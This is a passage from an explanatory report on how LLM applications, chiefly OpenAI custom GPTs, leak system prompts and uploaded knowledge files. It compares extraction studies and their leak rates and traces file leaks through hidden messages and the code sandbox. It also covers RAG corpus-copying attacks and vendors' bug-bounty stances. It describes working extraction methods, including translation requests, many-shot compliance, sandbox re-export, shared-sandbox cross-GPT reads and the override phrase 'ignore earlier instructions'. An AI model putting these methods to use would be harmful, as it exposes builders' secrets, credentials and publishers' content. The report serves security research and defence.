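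Applications seem to differ considerably in how easily they leak. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) tested popular GPTs over several rounds. In one group, extraction worked every time on 229 GPTs and failed every time on 44, while only 10 leaked at first and later stopped. In another group, it worked every time on 110 and failed every time on 12, while 36 leaked at first and later stopped. When failures persist like this, repeating the same attack succeeds less often than the formula predicts, and an attacker does better to change the method.

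The three-attempt rule and the seven-in-ten rule can also give different results for the same application. An application that leaks in half of its replies has an 87.5% chance of being classified as leaking under the first rule and, for a single request, a 17% chance under the second.

A smaller test by Yu and colleagues shows the effect of the attempt limit when the hidden text is known. They built four GPTs, each with a popular style of defensive instruction. Two hid a system prompt and two hid a file, and one GPT in each pair had a code sandbox. Four of the authors, all experienced in attacking language models, then had up to ten queries against each GPT.

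The four attackers succeeded in 13 of the 16 pairings of attacker and GPT, but only four of those successes took three queries or fewer. All three failures involved the system prompt in the GPT without a sandbox, which only one attacker extracted, on the ninth query. With the sandbox on, all four attackers got the prompt, in two to nine queries. Four attackers and one prompt are weak evidence about defensive instructions in general, but the results show how much a verdict of "secure" can depend on how many queries the tester tries.

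### Larger samples of custom GPTs

*A First Look at GPT Apps* was also the first of several studies to test thousands of GPTs. It covered the 10,000 most popular over five months in 2024 and, according to Wu and colleagues, found nearly 90% of system prompts exposed. The success rate of extraction among each week's top 500 fell by more than 10% from March, perhaps because builders of popular GPTs were improving their defences, then rose again in mid-April.

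*Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, 2025) reports the highest leak rate. Of 10,000 custom GPTs, more than 98.8% leaked in response to at least one of several requests, and about half of the rest leaked over a longer conversation. Of the GPTs with defences, 77.5% leaked in response to basic requests, close to the lower limit of 80% that follows from the six-platform data.

Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, report an even larger sample of 14,904 GPTs, drawn at random from a list of 349,000. This makes it more representative than a list of favourites. But their counts by category show that they tested only about 4,648 for prompt leakage, including 200 each from "Other" and "None", the two categories that contain most of the sample.

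In total, 4,318 (92.9%) leaked, although the study's abstract gives 92.2%. The reduced sample probably had little effect on the estimate, because those two categories leaked at 92.5% and 93%, similar to the rest. The scoring is a greater concern, because the researchers did not describe checking the replies against the original prompts. An automated tool sent one prepared request, and the researchers recorded each reply as vulnerable or not.

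To find out which models the study's most and least resistant GPTs ran on, the researchers asked the GPTs. Those that answered named GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers accepted these answers and concluded that the underlying model did not explain the differences in resistance. But models can be wrong about what they are. In a study by Zheng and colleagues, 11 named the wrong developer.

Wu and colleagues tested a smaller group, the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the store, when GPTs ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5. One basic request extracted the prompts of 80.2% of them (77 of 96, inferred from the paper's percentages). The researchers then tried a dozen stronger methods on the other 19. Three well-known tricks, including telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, worked on none of them. The best method, which fills the conversation with many examples of a model complying, worked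 on 16. In total, at least 93 of the 96 GPTs (97%) leaked their prompts.

The same researchers thus got both 80% and 97% from the same sample of GPTs. The number and strength of the requests could explain most of the difference between Wei's result and the others. Popularity may also explain some of it, since Ogundoyin and colleagues found that less popular GPTs were generally easier to attack.

Wu and colleagues also partly checked whether the leaked text was authentic. They rebuilt some of the GPTs from the text they had recovered, attacked the copies and found that the output accurately matched what they had put in. This makes it more likely that the original leaks were real, although some of the recovered text could still have been invented.

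The table below compares these studies with two that tested models instead of finished applications. One is the automated attack by Zheng and colleagues. In the other, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini planted a secret themselves, so they could check for leaks without needing someone else's original prompt.

| Study | Year | Sample | Attempts | What counted as a leak | Leak rate |
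|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 2023 | 216 custom GPTs | Up to 3 per attack | Wanted information in any attempt | 97.2% |
| *A First Look at GPT Apps* | 2024 | Top 10,000 GPTs | Repeated rounds over five months | Recovery of a system prompt | Nearly 90% |
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | 2025 | About 4,648 custom GPTs | One prepared request | Yes-or-no judgement of the reply | 92.9% |
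| Wei | 2025 | 10,000 custom GPTs | Several requests | Success with at least one request | Over 98.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | 2025 | 96 top-ranked GPTs | One basic request, over several trials | Prompt printed as asked, consistently | 80.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | 2026 | 1,200 applications on six platforms | 10 runs of each request | Developer's confirmation, or 7 of 10 runs and two reviewers | 88.7% |
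| Zheng and colleagues | 2026 | 41 models | Up to 20 | Agreement between replies of at least 0.7 | 100% |
| Serpa and colleagues | 2026 | 363 models | No fixed limit | Exact copy of a planted code | 81.5% |

### Whether newer models leak less

Serpa and colleagues put a random code of 16 letters and digits in a system prompt that told the model never to reveal it in any form, including translations and riddles. They gave this prompt to every text model listed in OpenRouter's catalogue on 6 October 2026. An AI agent then tried to extract the code, with a human researcher steering it much of the time. There are about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> possible codes, so a model that prints the right one has not guessed it.

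The agent got the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 85.5% of the 346 that could be tested. The other 17 were impossible to test, for example because they produced only sound. Most of the successful attacks were simple. Asking a model to translate its instructions into French worked on 116 models, although this method had an advantage because the agent tried it first, when the easy targets were still left.

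Fifty models resisted extraction, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Results for some of the better-known models show where resistance changed within each company's series of models.

| Company | Revealed the code | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models |
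| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 and 4.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, Kimi K3 | None |

The latest models from the first four companies seem to protect a secret better than their predecessors, even though the agent had more chances against them than against the models that leaked early. After its unattended attacks stalled, the agent had about 2,700 more conversations, nearly all with models that had not yet leaked, and obtained one more code.

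However, newer models were not always more resistant. GPT-5 did not reveal the code, but the later GPT-5.1 did. New models from DeepSeek and Moonshot also revealed it, while the larger of two Hermes 3 models, both variants of 2024 models from Meta, did not. The attacking agent ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the models that revealed the code, and a more capable attacker might have extracted it from more models.

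Closed models had already shown more resistance in January 2026. Zheng and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 turns to reach their success threshold on closed models, compared with 1.3 on fine-tunes (existing models trained further for a particular use). But that threshold measured whether replies agreed with each other, not whether they were accurate.

A planted code confirms whether extracted text is real, but it doesn't measure whether the rest of the prompt leaked. A model that paraphrased every other instruction but left out the code would count as secure. The code also came with an explicit instruction to protect it, and roughly half of builders do not write such an instruction.

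The leak rates for live applications mostly predate the models that resisted extraction, so they may overstate the risk for an application that runs on one of those models today. Many applications will run on other models, because builders often choose cheaper ones. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, leaked its code in the same test, although GPT-5 did not.

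## How uploaded files get out

The Lisbon agency's two knowledge files are more exposed than its five sentences of instructions, because more software handles them. The platform stores the files, searches them, copies them into a code sandbox if the agency has switched one on, and sends messages about them to each customer's browser. Researchers have obtained file data at each of these stages, sometimes without asking the model for anything.

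### Degrees of leakage

A user may learn only that a file exists, and perhaps its type and size. The title reveals more, since a hotelier who sees that the agency's spreadsheet is called "Hotel commissions 2026" knows what to look for. A user may see passages from the file a few at a time. The full text would give a rival every rate and commission, and the original file may also contain formulas, hidden columns and the name of the employee who last edited it.

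Any of these can leak without the others. A model may quote a passage without naming the file it came from, and a server may send a list of titles and no text.

Sometimes the model prints, word for word, passages that the platform gave it to answer a question. In other cases, the platform fails to enforce access rights, and its servers send users data that only the builder should have. A defensive instruction may influence what the model prints, but not what a server sends. Data from the server is also genuine, whereas a model may invent a file name or a paragraph.

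### Five routes on OpenAI's platform

*When GPT Spills the Tea* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces knowledge files through OpenAI's whole system for custom GPTs and identifies five ways the files can leak.

| Route | Where the data appeared | What a user could get |
|---|---|---|
| Store metadata | Data behind the GPT Store's search results | Number, types and ID codes of files |
| Start-up message | A hidden message at the start of each conversation | Titles, types, sizes and ID codes |
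| Retrieval messages | Hidden messages from the file search tool | Titles and full text of the smaller files |
| Code sandbox | A download link in the chat | Original files |
| Answer | The visible reply | Titles and content, sometimes incomplete or invented |

The researchers say the leaks through metadata and hidden messages happened because servers sent the browser more than it needed. They class leaks through both the sandbox and the model's answers as broken access control, meaning that the system failed to stop people from getting what they had no right to. That label fits the sandbox better, because builders upload files for the model to use in its answers, and no rule on the server specifies which sentences it may quote.

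In July 2024, a program searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and collected the metadata for 651,022 GPTs. Of these, 154,870 (23.8%) had knowledge files, an average of four each. PDFs were by far the most common type.

The researchers then tried to open the 1,000 most used GPTs and 500 others chosen at random. They reached 1,466, sent each a message, and recorded the replies along with 11,820 messages that passed between OpenAI's servers and the browser. They could not test the whole store this way because one account would have needed more than five years at OpenAI's limit of 40 messages every three hours.

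The start-up message listed the GPT's files. It was marked as not for display, but the browser still received it, so users who inspected their own web traffic could read the list. Many of the titles were the default names of images made with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which a builder would probably not mind exposing.

### Smallest files first

The retrieval messages exposed far more. After the start-up message, many GPTs called their file search tool several times, and each call sent the browser the title and text of one file. These calls exposed 55.3% of the knowledge files in the GPTs tested. The researchers got the same hidden messages whether they asked for a list of files or sent a single blank space.

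In each GPT, the exposed files were always the smallest. The tool worked upwards by size until the total reached about 100,000 tokens, then left out the rest. If a GPT's files have sizes *s*<sub>1</sub> ≤ *s*<sub>2</sub> ≤ *s*<sub>3</sub> and so on, file *k* was exposed when

*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub> + … + *s*<sub>k</sub> ≤ about 100,000

Suppose the Lisbon spreadsheet has 5,000 tokens and the walking guide 27,000. The total is 32,000, so every customer's browser would have received both files in full, including the commissions. If the agency had added an 80,000-token rail timetable, the total would have been 112,000 and the browsers would not have received the timetable.

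OpenAI has not documented this behaviour, and Shen and colleagues inferred the limit from the files they saw. They suggest that the platform prepared files for searching in order of size. One of their example messages contains the command "context_stuff", which points to a slightly different explanation, that the platform may have put short files into the model's input whole instead of selecting passages from them. If so, the commission column would have been in the assistant's input from the start of every conversation, whatever the customer asked.

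File type also mattered. The messages exposed 320 of 360 .docx files (89%) and 1,752 of 3,404 PDFs (51%). File size might explain this gap, but Python files are usually short, and the messages exposed only 2 of 37. They exposed no images, videos or zip archives.

### The code sandbox

When a builder switched on Code Interpreter, OpenAI's tool for running code, the platform put all of the GPT's knowledge files into a folder in the sandbox. The model could then produce a download link for a file. The link worked for the builder, but other users got a "file not found" error.

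That check covered only the uploaded file, not copies of its contents. Code in the sandbox had to read the file to analyse it, and the platform let users download new files that the code wrote, so a user could download the contents in a new file. This is a clear case of broken access control, because OpenAI had a rule about who could download the material but did not apply it to every way of getting the material out.

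Shen and colleagues tested 450 GPTs that had knowledge files.

| Code Interpreter | GPTs tested | GPTs that gave up original files | Files obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 296 | 284 (95.95%) | 1,177 of 1,266 |
| Off | 154 | 0 | 0 of 587 |

Of the 12 GPTs that resisted, six had a configuration error that stopped them from producing download links for anyone. The other six had defensive instructions, and the model refused to provide a link, but the contents of their files could still leak through the retrieval messages.

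The researchers went on to estimate how many GPTs in the store had the flaw. Their metadata showed 83,208 GPTs with both knowledge files and Code Interpreter, so they calculated:

83,208 × 95.95% ≈ 79,838 GPTs

They put the number of files at risk at 388,656. They also give a margin of error of 4.6 percentage points, but that figure is for all 450 GPTs and assumes the least favourable case, in which half of them leak. For the 296 with the tool on, the usual formula gives:

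0.9595 ± 1.96 × √(0.9595 × 0.0405 / 296) ≈ 0.9595 ± 0.0225

This puts the number of affected GPTs between about 78,000 and 81,700, if the 296 were a random sample of the 83,208. They may not have been, because Code Interpreter was on in 66% of the GPTs tested but in only 54% of the GPTs with files in the metadata, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Builders may have changed their settings after July 2024, or the sample may have over-represented some kinds of GPT. The leak rate with the tool on was so high that a skewed sample probably would not change the estimate much, but the true margin of error is wider than the one calculated.

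The estimate also leaves out GPTs that the store's search did not return, such as private ones.

### Whether the answer names real files

Before Shen and colleagues' study, researchers usually counted a file leak when a GPT named a file or printed something that looked like its contents. Yu and colleagues, for example, reported a 100% success rate for file leakage. Shen and colleagues had the real titles from the hidden messages, so they asked each GPT to list its files and compared the reply with the true list.

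| Code Interpreter | Files | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 4,515 | 0.842 | 0.879 |
| Off | 2,005 | 0.654 | 0.676 |

Precision is the share of named files that existed. Some GPTs left files out, and some made them up. The tool probably helped because code can read the actual contents of a folder, while a model without it has to answer from the text it has been given. A study that accepted every file name would have counted some invented names as leaks, particularly among GPTs without the tool.

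The test covered titles only. A model that gets a title right may still invent the chapter it claims to be quoting.

Shen and colleagues also built their own applications on two other platforms, using four test files. On Poe, the application summarised its files when asked, and a "View sources" button showed users the titles and contents. Poe appears to offer that button to let users check answers, so some disclosure there is probably intended. On FlowGPT, a smaller platform, the application refused every request, and the researchers found no leak in the metadata or messages. With so few tests, this result mainly shows that the faults in OpenAI's system were avoidable.

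### Copyrighted material in the files

Two of the researchers separately reviewed 566 of the PDFs they had obtained, and their verdicts agreed 94.7% of the time. They judged 163 (28.8%) to be infringing, 365 to be legitimate or possibly so, and 38 to be unclear. The infringing files included books from Springer, Elsevier and O'Reilly, training materials for professional exams priced at over $2,000, and an internal document from a listed company worth about $400 million.

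Shen and colleagues counted a PDF as infringing if it had an explicit notice forbidding reproduction. They classed lecture slides, research papers and openly licensed works as legitimate, and files with only a copyright symbol as unclear. They call the result an approximate lower bound, but the count could be too high or too low. A notice does not show that the builder lacked permission. The listed company's document, for instance, could have come from an employee entitled to upload it. A research paper without a notice can also belong to a publisher that never agreed to the upload.

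In some of these cases, the likely victim is a publisher, although a leak is usually thought of as a builder losing its own work. The publisher may have lost control of its book when the builder uploaded it, before any user extracted it.

### Earlier and later counts

A year earlier, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, extracted knowledge files from 412 of 1,000 GPTs, or 41.2%. They favoured GPTs with tools for code and files, which would tend to raise the rate, but they do not state that every GPT in the sample had knowledge files, and any without them would lower it. The 41.2% is therefore hard to compare with the 95.95%. The two studies do agree about the sandbox, as the GPTs that resisted extraction had a setting that kept users from running code.

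Su and colleagues also found that the platform isolated users from each other but ran all the GPTs that one user opened within a short period in the same sandbox. An attacker could therefore make a GPT with no protections, open it after the target, and use it to read the target's files. Even a perfect defensive instruction would not have protected the Lisbon agency's spreadsheet from this attack, because the attacker would have been talking to a different GPT.

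Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT*, a security researcher's post on the same problem, adds that a hostile GPT could also write files that another GPT would later read. According to the post, OpenAI responded by switching Code Interpreter off by default in new GPTs. Builders could still switch it on, and in July 2024 more than half of the GPTs with knowledge files had it on.

The December 2025 study of GPT components by Wu and colleagues suggests that few leading GPTs have files that could leak. Only five of the 96 top-ranked GPTs (5.2%) used knowledge files, compared with nearly a quarter of all GPTs in the store. The researchers inferred this from the extracted system prompts, so they could have missed files the prompts didn't mention.

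All 24 files in those five GPTs leaked when the researchers asked for them directly. They leaked again when the researchers put the request in another program's window, such as a code editor, and told the GPT to read it there. The 100% rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because 17 of the files belonged to one GPT, a programming assistant called Grimoire. The request asked for "details" of the files, so a success may not have produced a file's full text.

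### Copying a collection one question at a time

An attacker who can't download a file may still be able to copy it through the chat. This may be possible in any application that searches documents and gives the model the results, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Each message needs one part that makes the search return useful passages and another that gets the model to repeat them. The attacker changes the topic each time to collect different passages.

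*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on ten open models, using Wikipedia articles too recent to be in their training data. Larger models tended to copy more accurately. On ROUGE-L, the word-order measure, Llama-2 scored 80 out of 100 with 7 billion parameters and 90 with 70 billion. Training models to follow instructions also made them better at following an attacker's instructions, and it made the biggest difference, adding about 66 points on average.

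The researchers then tested 25 custom GPTs in fields such as law, finance and medicine. As of March 2024, all 25 leaked passages within two messages, at about 750 words per message. With 100 questions to each of two other GPTs, the researchers recovered 41.73% of the first Harry Potter book (77,000 words) from one and 3.22% of a Wikipedia collection (1,569,000 words) from the other.

The percentages make the larger collection look much safer, but the researchers took more text from it: about 50,000 words, compared with 32,000 from the book. A simple model shows why the book's percentage was higher. If each question returns *k* words at random from a collection of *N* words, the share recovered after *T* questions is about:

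1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)<sup>*T*</sup>

With *k* = 750 and *T* = 100, this gives 62% for the book and 4.7% for Wikipedia. The actual results were about two-thirds of that in both cases, probably because overlapping questions returned some of the same passages. For a walking guide of 20,000 words, the model predicts that a rival would have half the text after about 18 questions and 90% after 60. Overlap would raise those numbers, but a patient person could still type that many questions in a day or two.

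Later work has concentrated on reducing the overlap. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, compared six methods on medical questions, company emails, a Harry Potter text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. They scored the search stage separately from the answer:

*E* = different target items retrieved / all items retrieved, counting repeats

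If ten questions to the Lisbon assistant each return two rows of the spreadsheet, and 12 of those 20 rows are distinct, *E* is 60%. Search queries made of random text written by a language model scored 11.7% on average, because the model kept producing similar text. A method that chooses each query to be as far as possible from the material already recovered scored 60.9%.

These far-flung queries work well only if the attacker converts text into numbers with the same model as the target, and they look nothing like a customer's question. When the researchers set the search to ignore weak matches, the queries' score fell from 60.9% to 24.0%. The score of IKEA, a method that asks natural questions on one topic after another, rose from 24.5% to 31.3%. It could rise because the filter also removed weak matches from the total.

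IKEA also got past a filter that looks for requests to copy text, which blocked almost all the other attacks. But because IKEA never asks for exact wording, the model usually replies with a paraphrase. That is a poor substitute if the file is a novel, but a room rate is just as useful in a different sentence. A rival could ask the Lisbon assistant for the price of a double room at each hotel, as any customer might, and rebuild the rate column. The commission column would be safer, because answers to ordinary customer questions wouldn't need to include it.

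*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, November 2026) further reduced the number of queries needed to copy a collection. The program changes queries token by token, without another language model, and rejects those too similar to what it has already covered. It needed up to 6.77 times fewer queries than existing methods to recover half of a collection. Against five targets with defences, it recovered between 50.7% and 96.3% of the collection, and it beat the other methods on four of them.

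### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has known since the first days of custom GPTs that users could download files. The Decoder's *OpenAI's custom ChatGPTs might let users download your uploaded knowledge files* (2023) reported the problem on 10 November, four days after the launch. By 14 November the upload page warned builders that users could download files when Code Interpreter was on. OpenAI seems to have added the access check later, since Shen and colleagues found that ordinary download links no longer worked for users. They think the check also explains why *A First Look at GPT Apps* had little success downloading files.

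There is less evidence on whether OpenAI has fixed the faults that Shen and colleagues found. The company acknowledged their report, but their paper records no fix. Wu and colleagues found that in 2025 models still disclosed file details and the platform still kept builders' and users' files in the same sandbox folder. They did not test whether users could download the original files or read file text in hidden messages. As of 2026, OpenAI's guide for builders lists Code Interpreter as an option and gives no warning about downloads.

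The question will soon no longer apply to custom GPTs, because OpenAI is replacing them with plugins. According to OpenAI's *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, the last Enterprise GPTs, in workspaces that meet the US government's FedRAMP security standard or have an approved extension, retire on 11 February 2027. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* says that a GPT that has been moved to a plugin stays available until its retirement date but becomes read-only. A builder who wants to remove a file from it or switch off Code Interpreter should therefore do so before migrating.

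Plugins can also hold reference files. The leak rates for GPTs do not apply to plugins, because most of the five routes depended on how OpenAI had built one system. But users can probably still copy a file through the chat wherever the model can read the file and they can question the model.

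## What a leaked prompt exposes, and whether a leak is a vulnerability

A customer who extracts the Lisbon assistant's five sentences has learned something the agency wanted to hide. Security organisations and software companies disagree about whether the customer has also found a vulnerability, meaning a fault that lets someone cause harm. The answer depends largely on what the agency was relying on the hidden text to do.

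### Secrets and controls

A secret is information that causes harm when the wrong person learns it, while a security control is a barrier that prevents harm as long as nobody gets past it. The agency's commission rates are a secret, because a rival who reads them gains an advantage even if the assistant still works perfectly. The rule against giving a price without a date works more like a control. A customer who has never seen the rule can still get the assistant to quote a winter price for August, and the agency may lose money as a result.

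To find out what a sentence in the prompt is for, the agency can ask what would go wrong if it printed the sentence on its website, and what would go wrong if the model didn't follow it. Some sentences would cause problems in both cases. For example, customers who read that the assistant puts partner hotels first may stop trusting its advice, but if the model doesn't follow that rule, the partner hotels lose bookings.

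A system prompt is a poor place for secrets or security controls, because the model can repeat anything in its input and can fail to follow any instruction. A defensive instruction adds to the problem, because it is a control that sits in the same text as the secrets it protects.

### What leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted what they found in the 1,064 applications that they judged to have leaked.

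| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | 1,064 | The application's task and operating rules |
| Workflow details | 5.1% | 54 | How the application calls its tools, with their inputs and outputs |
| Knowledge content | 4.7% | 50 | Private documents |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 | Names, email addresses, phone numbers, home addresses |
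| Credentials | 1.6% | 17 | Access keys, private addresses of services |
| Internal defence rules | 0.8% | 9 | Rules for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection |

The five rarer kinds in the table add up to 15.1%, so about 85% of the leaks exposed only task logic. The share is higher if some prompts contained several of the rarer kinds. Most of the disagreement about whether a leak is a vulnerability is therefore about task logic.

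Few applications leak credentials, but these leaks can do the most damage. One travel-planning application leaked the key it used to plan routes with Amap, a Chinese mapping service. Until the developer cancelled the key, anyone who extracted it could have made map requests on the developer's account. In a store of 100,000 applications with the same rates, about 1,400 would leak a credential.

The internal defence rules came mostly from one platform and were instructions for the underlying model on how to resist attacks. They probably belonged to the platform operator or the model provider, so a leak from one small application may have exposed rules that protected many other applications.

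### The prompt as property

Yang and colleagues compare a system prompt to a program's code and the model to the general-purpose machine that runs it. Any travel agency can rent the model that the Lisbon agency uses, so one assistant is better than another because of its prompt and files. A rival who copies them gets the results of the builder's testing for free. A software company would treat a fault that exposed its source code as a security failure, and on this view a builder should treat a leaked prompt the same way.

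Developers also cannot fix the fault themselves. Yang and colleagues reported the leaks mainly to the platforms, because they attribute them to the platforms' weak separation between prompts and users. Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could get the text at all. This is understandable on a platform with a confidentiality setting, such as Poe. If a user can still read the prompt, the platform has failed to provide the confidentiality it offered, regardless of the text's value.

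A leak can also help a later attack, because the prompt may list the application's tools and the conditions under which it refuses a request.

This position is weakest on how much a leaked prompt is worth. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measures do not show how useful a leaked prompt is to an attacker, and they suggest testing whether it helps someone clone the application. A rival may also get much of the benefit without a leak, judging by the clones Qian and colleagues built.

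### The prompt as neither secret nor control

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of the main security risks in software. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* starts from the opposite assumption, that a builder should not treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. If a leaked prompt contains a password, the builder's mistake was putting it there. If the prompt contains rules about which users may do what, the mistake was relying on a language model to enforce them instead of ordinary software.

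OWASP adds that keeping a system prompt secret would achieve little even if it worked, because people who use an application for long enough can work out most of its restrictions from what it refuses and how it formats its answers.

OWASP lists prompt leakage among its ten risks, and Yang and colleagues cite the list as evidence that leakage is a leading security risk. But OWASP writes that disclosure "does not present the real risk" and attributes the danger to what the prompt contains and what the builder has delegated to the model.

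Not all of OWASP's examples fit this principle. In one, a bank chatbot's prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day, and an attacker who learns the limit can then exceed it. But a customer who knows the limit still cannot exceed it if the bank's own servers check each payment. If only the chatbot enforces the limit, a customer might exceed it by accident, so the missing server check matters much more than the leak.

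OWASP's position is persuasive about passwords and permissions, because a builder can move both to software that the model cannot read. That fix does not work for task logic, because the Lisbon assistant cannot follow a rule about partner hotels unless the model receives the rule or something equivalent. Telling the agency not to consider that rule a secret is sensible planning advice, but the agency may still lose something when a rival reads it. Whether the law would protect the rule as a trade secret is a separate question.

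OWASP has since widened the entry. It published a new edition of the list on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security company Invicti reports that "System Prompt Leakage" became "Hidden Context Exposure" and moved from seventh place to eighth. Besides the prompt, hidden context includes tool descriptions and policy information. *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an SC Media article produced with OWASP, advises assuming that people can discover all of it, keeping credentials out of it, and never making it the only control on what users may do.

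According to the security training company SecureFlag, such exposure matters for security when the text reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions or other details that materially increase what an attacker can do. SecureFlag also counts passages retrieved from knowledge files as hidden context. On that reading, the Lisbon agency should assume that customers can discover the commission column and remove it from the spreadsheet before uploading.

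### How companies grade a leak

All six platforms acknowledged Yang and colleagues' reports. Alibaba and Baidu graded the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities and gave some recognition under their bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting faults. The other four assigned no grade.

OpenAI is one of those four. Its bug bounty policy excludes model safety issues because they are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". That reason concerns whether the issues can be fixed, and it does not imply that leaks are harmless. OpenAI pays nothing for reports about the content of prompts and responses unless they show a further security effect that it can verify. OpenAI (2026) later added a Safety Bug Bounty that covers faults exposing its own proprietary information. That might include the prompt of an OpenAI product, but the wording does not mention prompts that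 belong to outside builders.

Google (2023) accepted reports of an extracted prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. In October 2025 it launched a separate AI reward programme, which pays up to $15,000 for getting sensitive data out of Google's main products, according to SecurityWeek.

Google excludes jailbreaks partly because they usually affect only the user's own session, as it explained in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. The same reasoning could apply to extracting Google's own prompts. It applies less well to a platform that hosts other people's applications, because a session involving only the attacker can still harm the application's builder.

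Microsoft has gone furthest in declining to treat prompt leaks as vulnerabilities. In 2023, the prompt for its Bing chat mode described its own rules as confidential. By 2024, Microsoft's bounty rules listed supposed system prompt leaks among the hallucinations that typically earned no reward. As of June 2026, under Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems, extracting a service's system prompt by any method "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Microsoft does count extracting what another user typed as a vulnerability, and rates it "important" if the data is confidential.

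Part of this difference may come from whose prompts were leaked. Google and Microsoft wrote their rules mainly for their own products and can decide how much a leak matters. Alibaba and Baidu received reports about applications built by others. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also hosts applications built by others and did not grade the leaks.

### Companies that publish their prompts

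Some companies publish their prompts. Anthropic publishes the core system prompt for its Claude apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, notes that it also publishes past versions, but not the prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork. The model also receives text that isn't published. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompt for current models is one version, used in some chats with web search turned off.

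xAI published the prompts for its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub after an incident in May 2025. Igor Babuschkin of xAI said "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", because users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. In July 2025, xAI blamed a series of antisemitic replies by Grok partly on an instruction that told it it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that sentence in the published history, and he criticised the company for updating the collection by hand. Users may therefore want to extract a prompt even after a company has published one, to check the published version.

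Developers did not usually publish their system prompts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not disclose the system prompts of their leading systems, and that Meta and DeepSeek did not disclose those of their own hosted services.

Anthropic and xAI evidently expect to lose little when people read these prompts. That supports OWASP's view that a well-designed prompt can be disclosed safely, but it is weak evidence about small builders. Both companies sell access to models that nobody can copy by reading a prompt, while the Lisbon agency rents its model and contributes only the prompt and the files.

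### A prompt with only tone rules

If the agency's prompt told the assistant only to be warm, be brief and use few exclamation marks, a leak would not give anyone access to anything. A customer who got the model to ignore these rules would receive a less pleasant answer. The prompt would fall outside both Google's 2023 criteria and Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability.

The property argument is also weak here, because every answer displays the tone. It would be stronger if the agency had spent months refining a long set of instructions for planning difficult journeys. Leaking those instructions could cause a real loss, but it would be a commercial one, and the agency could not undo it by changing a setting.

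### A prompt holding a password

Now suppose the agency adds its booking system password to the prompt so that the assistant can check for available rooms. Both positions treat the result as a vulnerability, since anyone who extracts the prompt can log in, but they disagree about how to fix it. Someone who blames the leak will try to stop the model from revealing the prompt, while someone who follows OWASP will move the password to a separate program that looks up rooms for the assistant and returns only the result.

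The second repair is better because it works even if the model prints its whole prompt, and it also keeps the password from the model provider, which doesn't need it. The agency should also change the password, since it cannot know who has already read it. Cancelling the Amap key had the same effect, but there is no comparable step for leaked task logic.

### A prompt whose refusal rules guard a tool

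Finally, suppose the assistant can issue refunds, and the only safeguard is a sentence in its prompt telling it to refuse customers whose trip starts within 14 days. A customer who extracts the sentence learns that the refund tool exists and which dates to claim. But another customer could get a refund by pleading or giving a false date, without having read the prompt. If the booking system checked the date before paying, the agency could safely publish the rule.

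A flaw in EmailGPT, a browser extension that helped people write emails in Gmail, shows how easily the two kinds of harm become mixed. According to *CVE-2024-5184 Detail* (NVD, 2024), its entry in the US government's vulnerability database, anyone with access to the service could make it leak its built-in prompts, run unwanted ones, or both. *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* (Alshehri, 2024) lists the consequences as lost intellectual property, denial of service and direct cost, since the service paid OpenAI for each request. An attacker could run up that bill without knowing the prompt. The advisory also links to the program's code on GitHub, so the prompt may have been public already.

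Alshehri gave the flaw a severity of 6.5 out of 10, which is medium. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5184* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists it at 9.1, which is critical. Both numbers use version 3 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. For a flaw whose effects stay within the affected program, the score is:

6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *I*)(1 − *A*)] + *E*, rounded up to one decimal place

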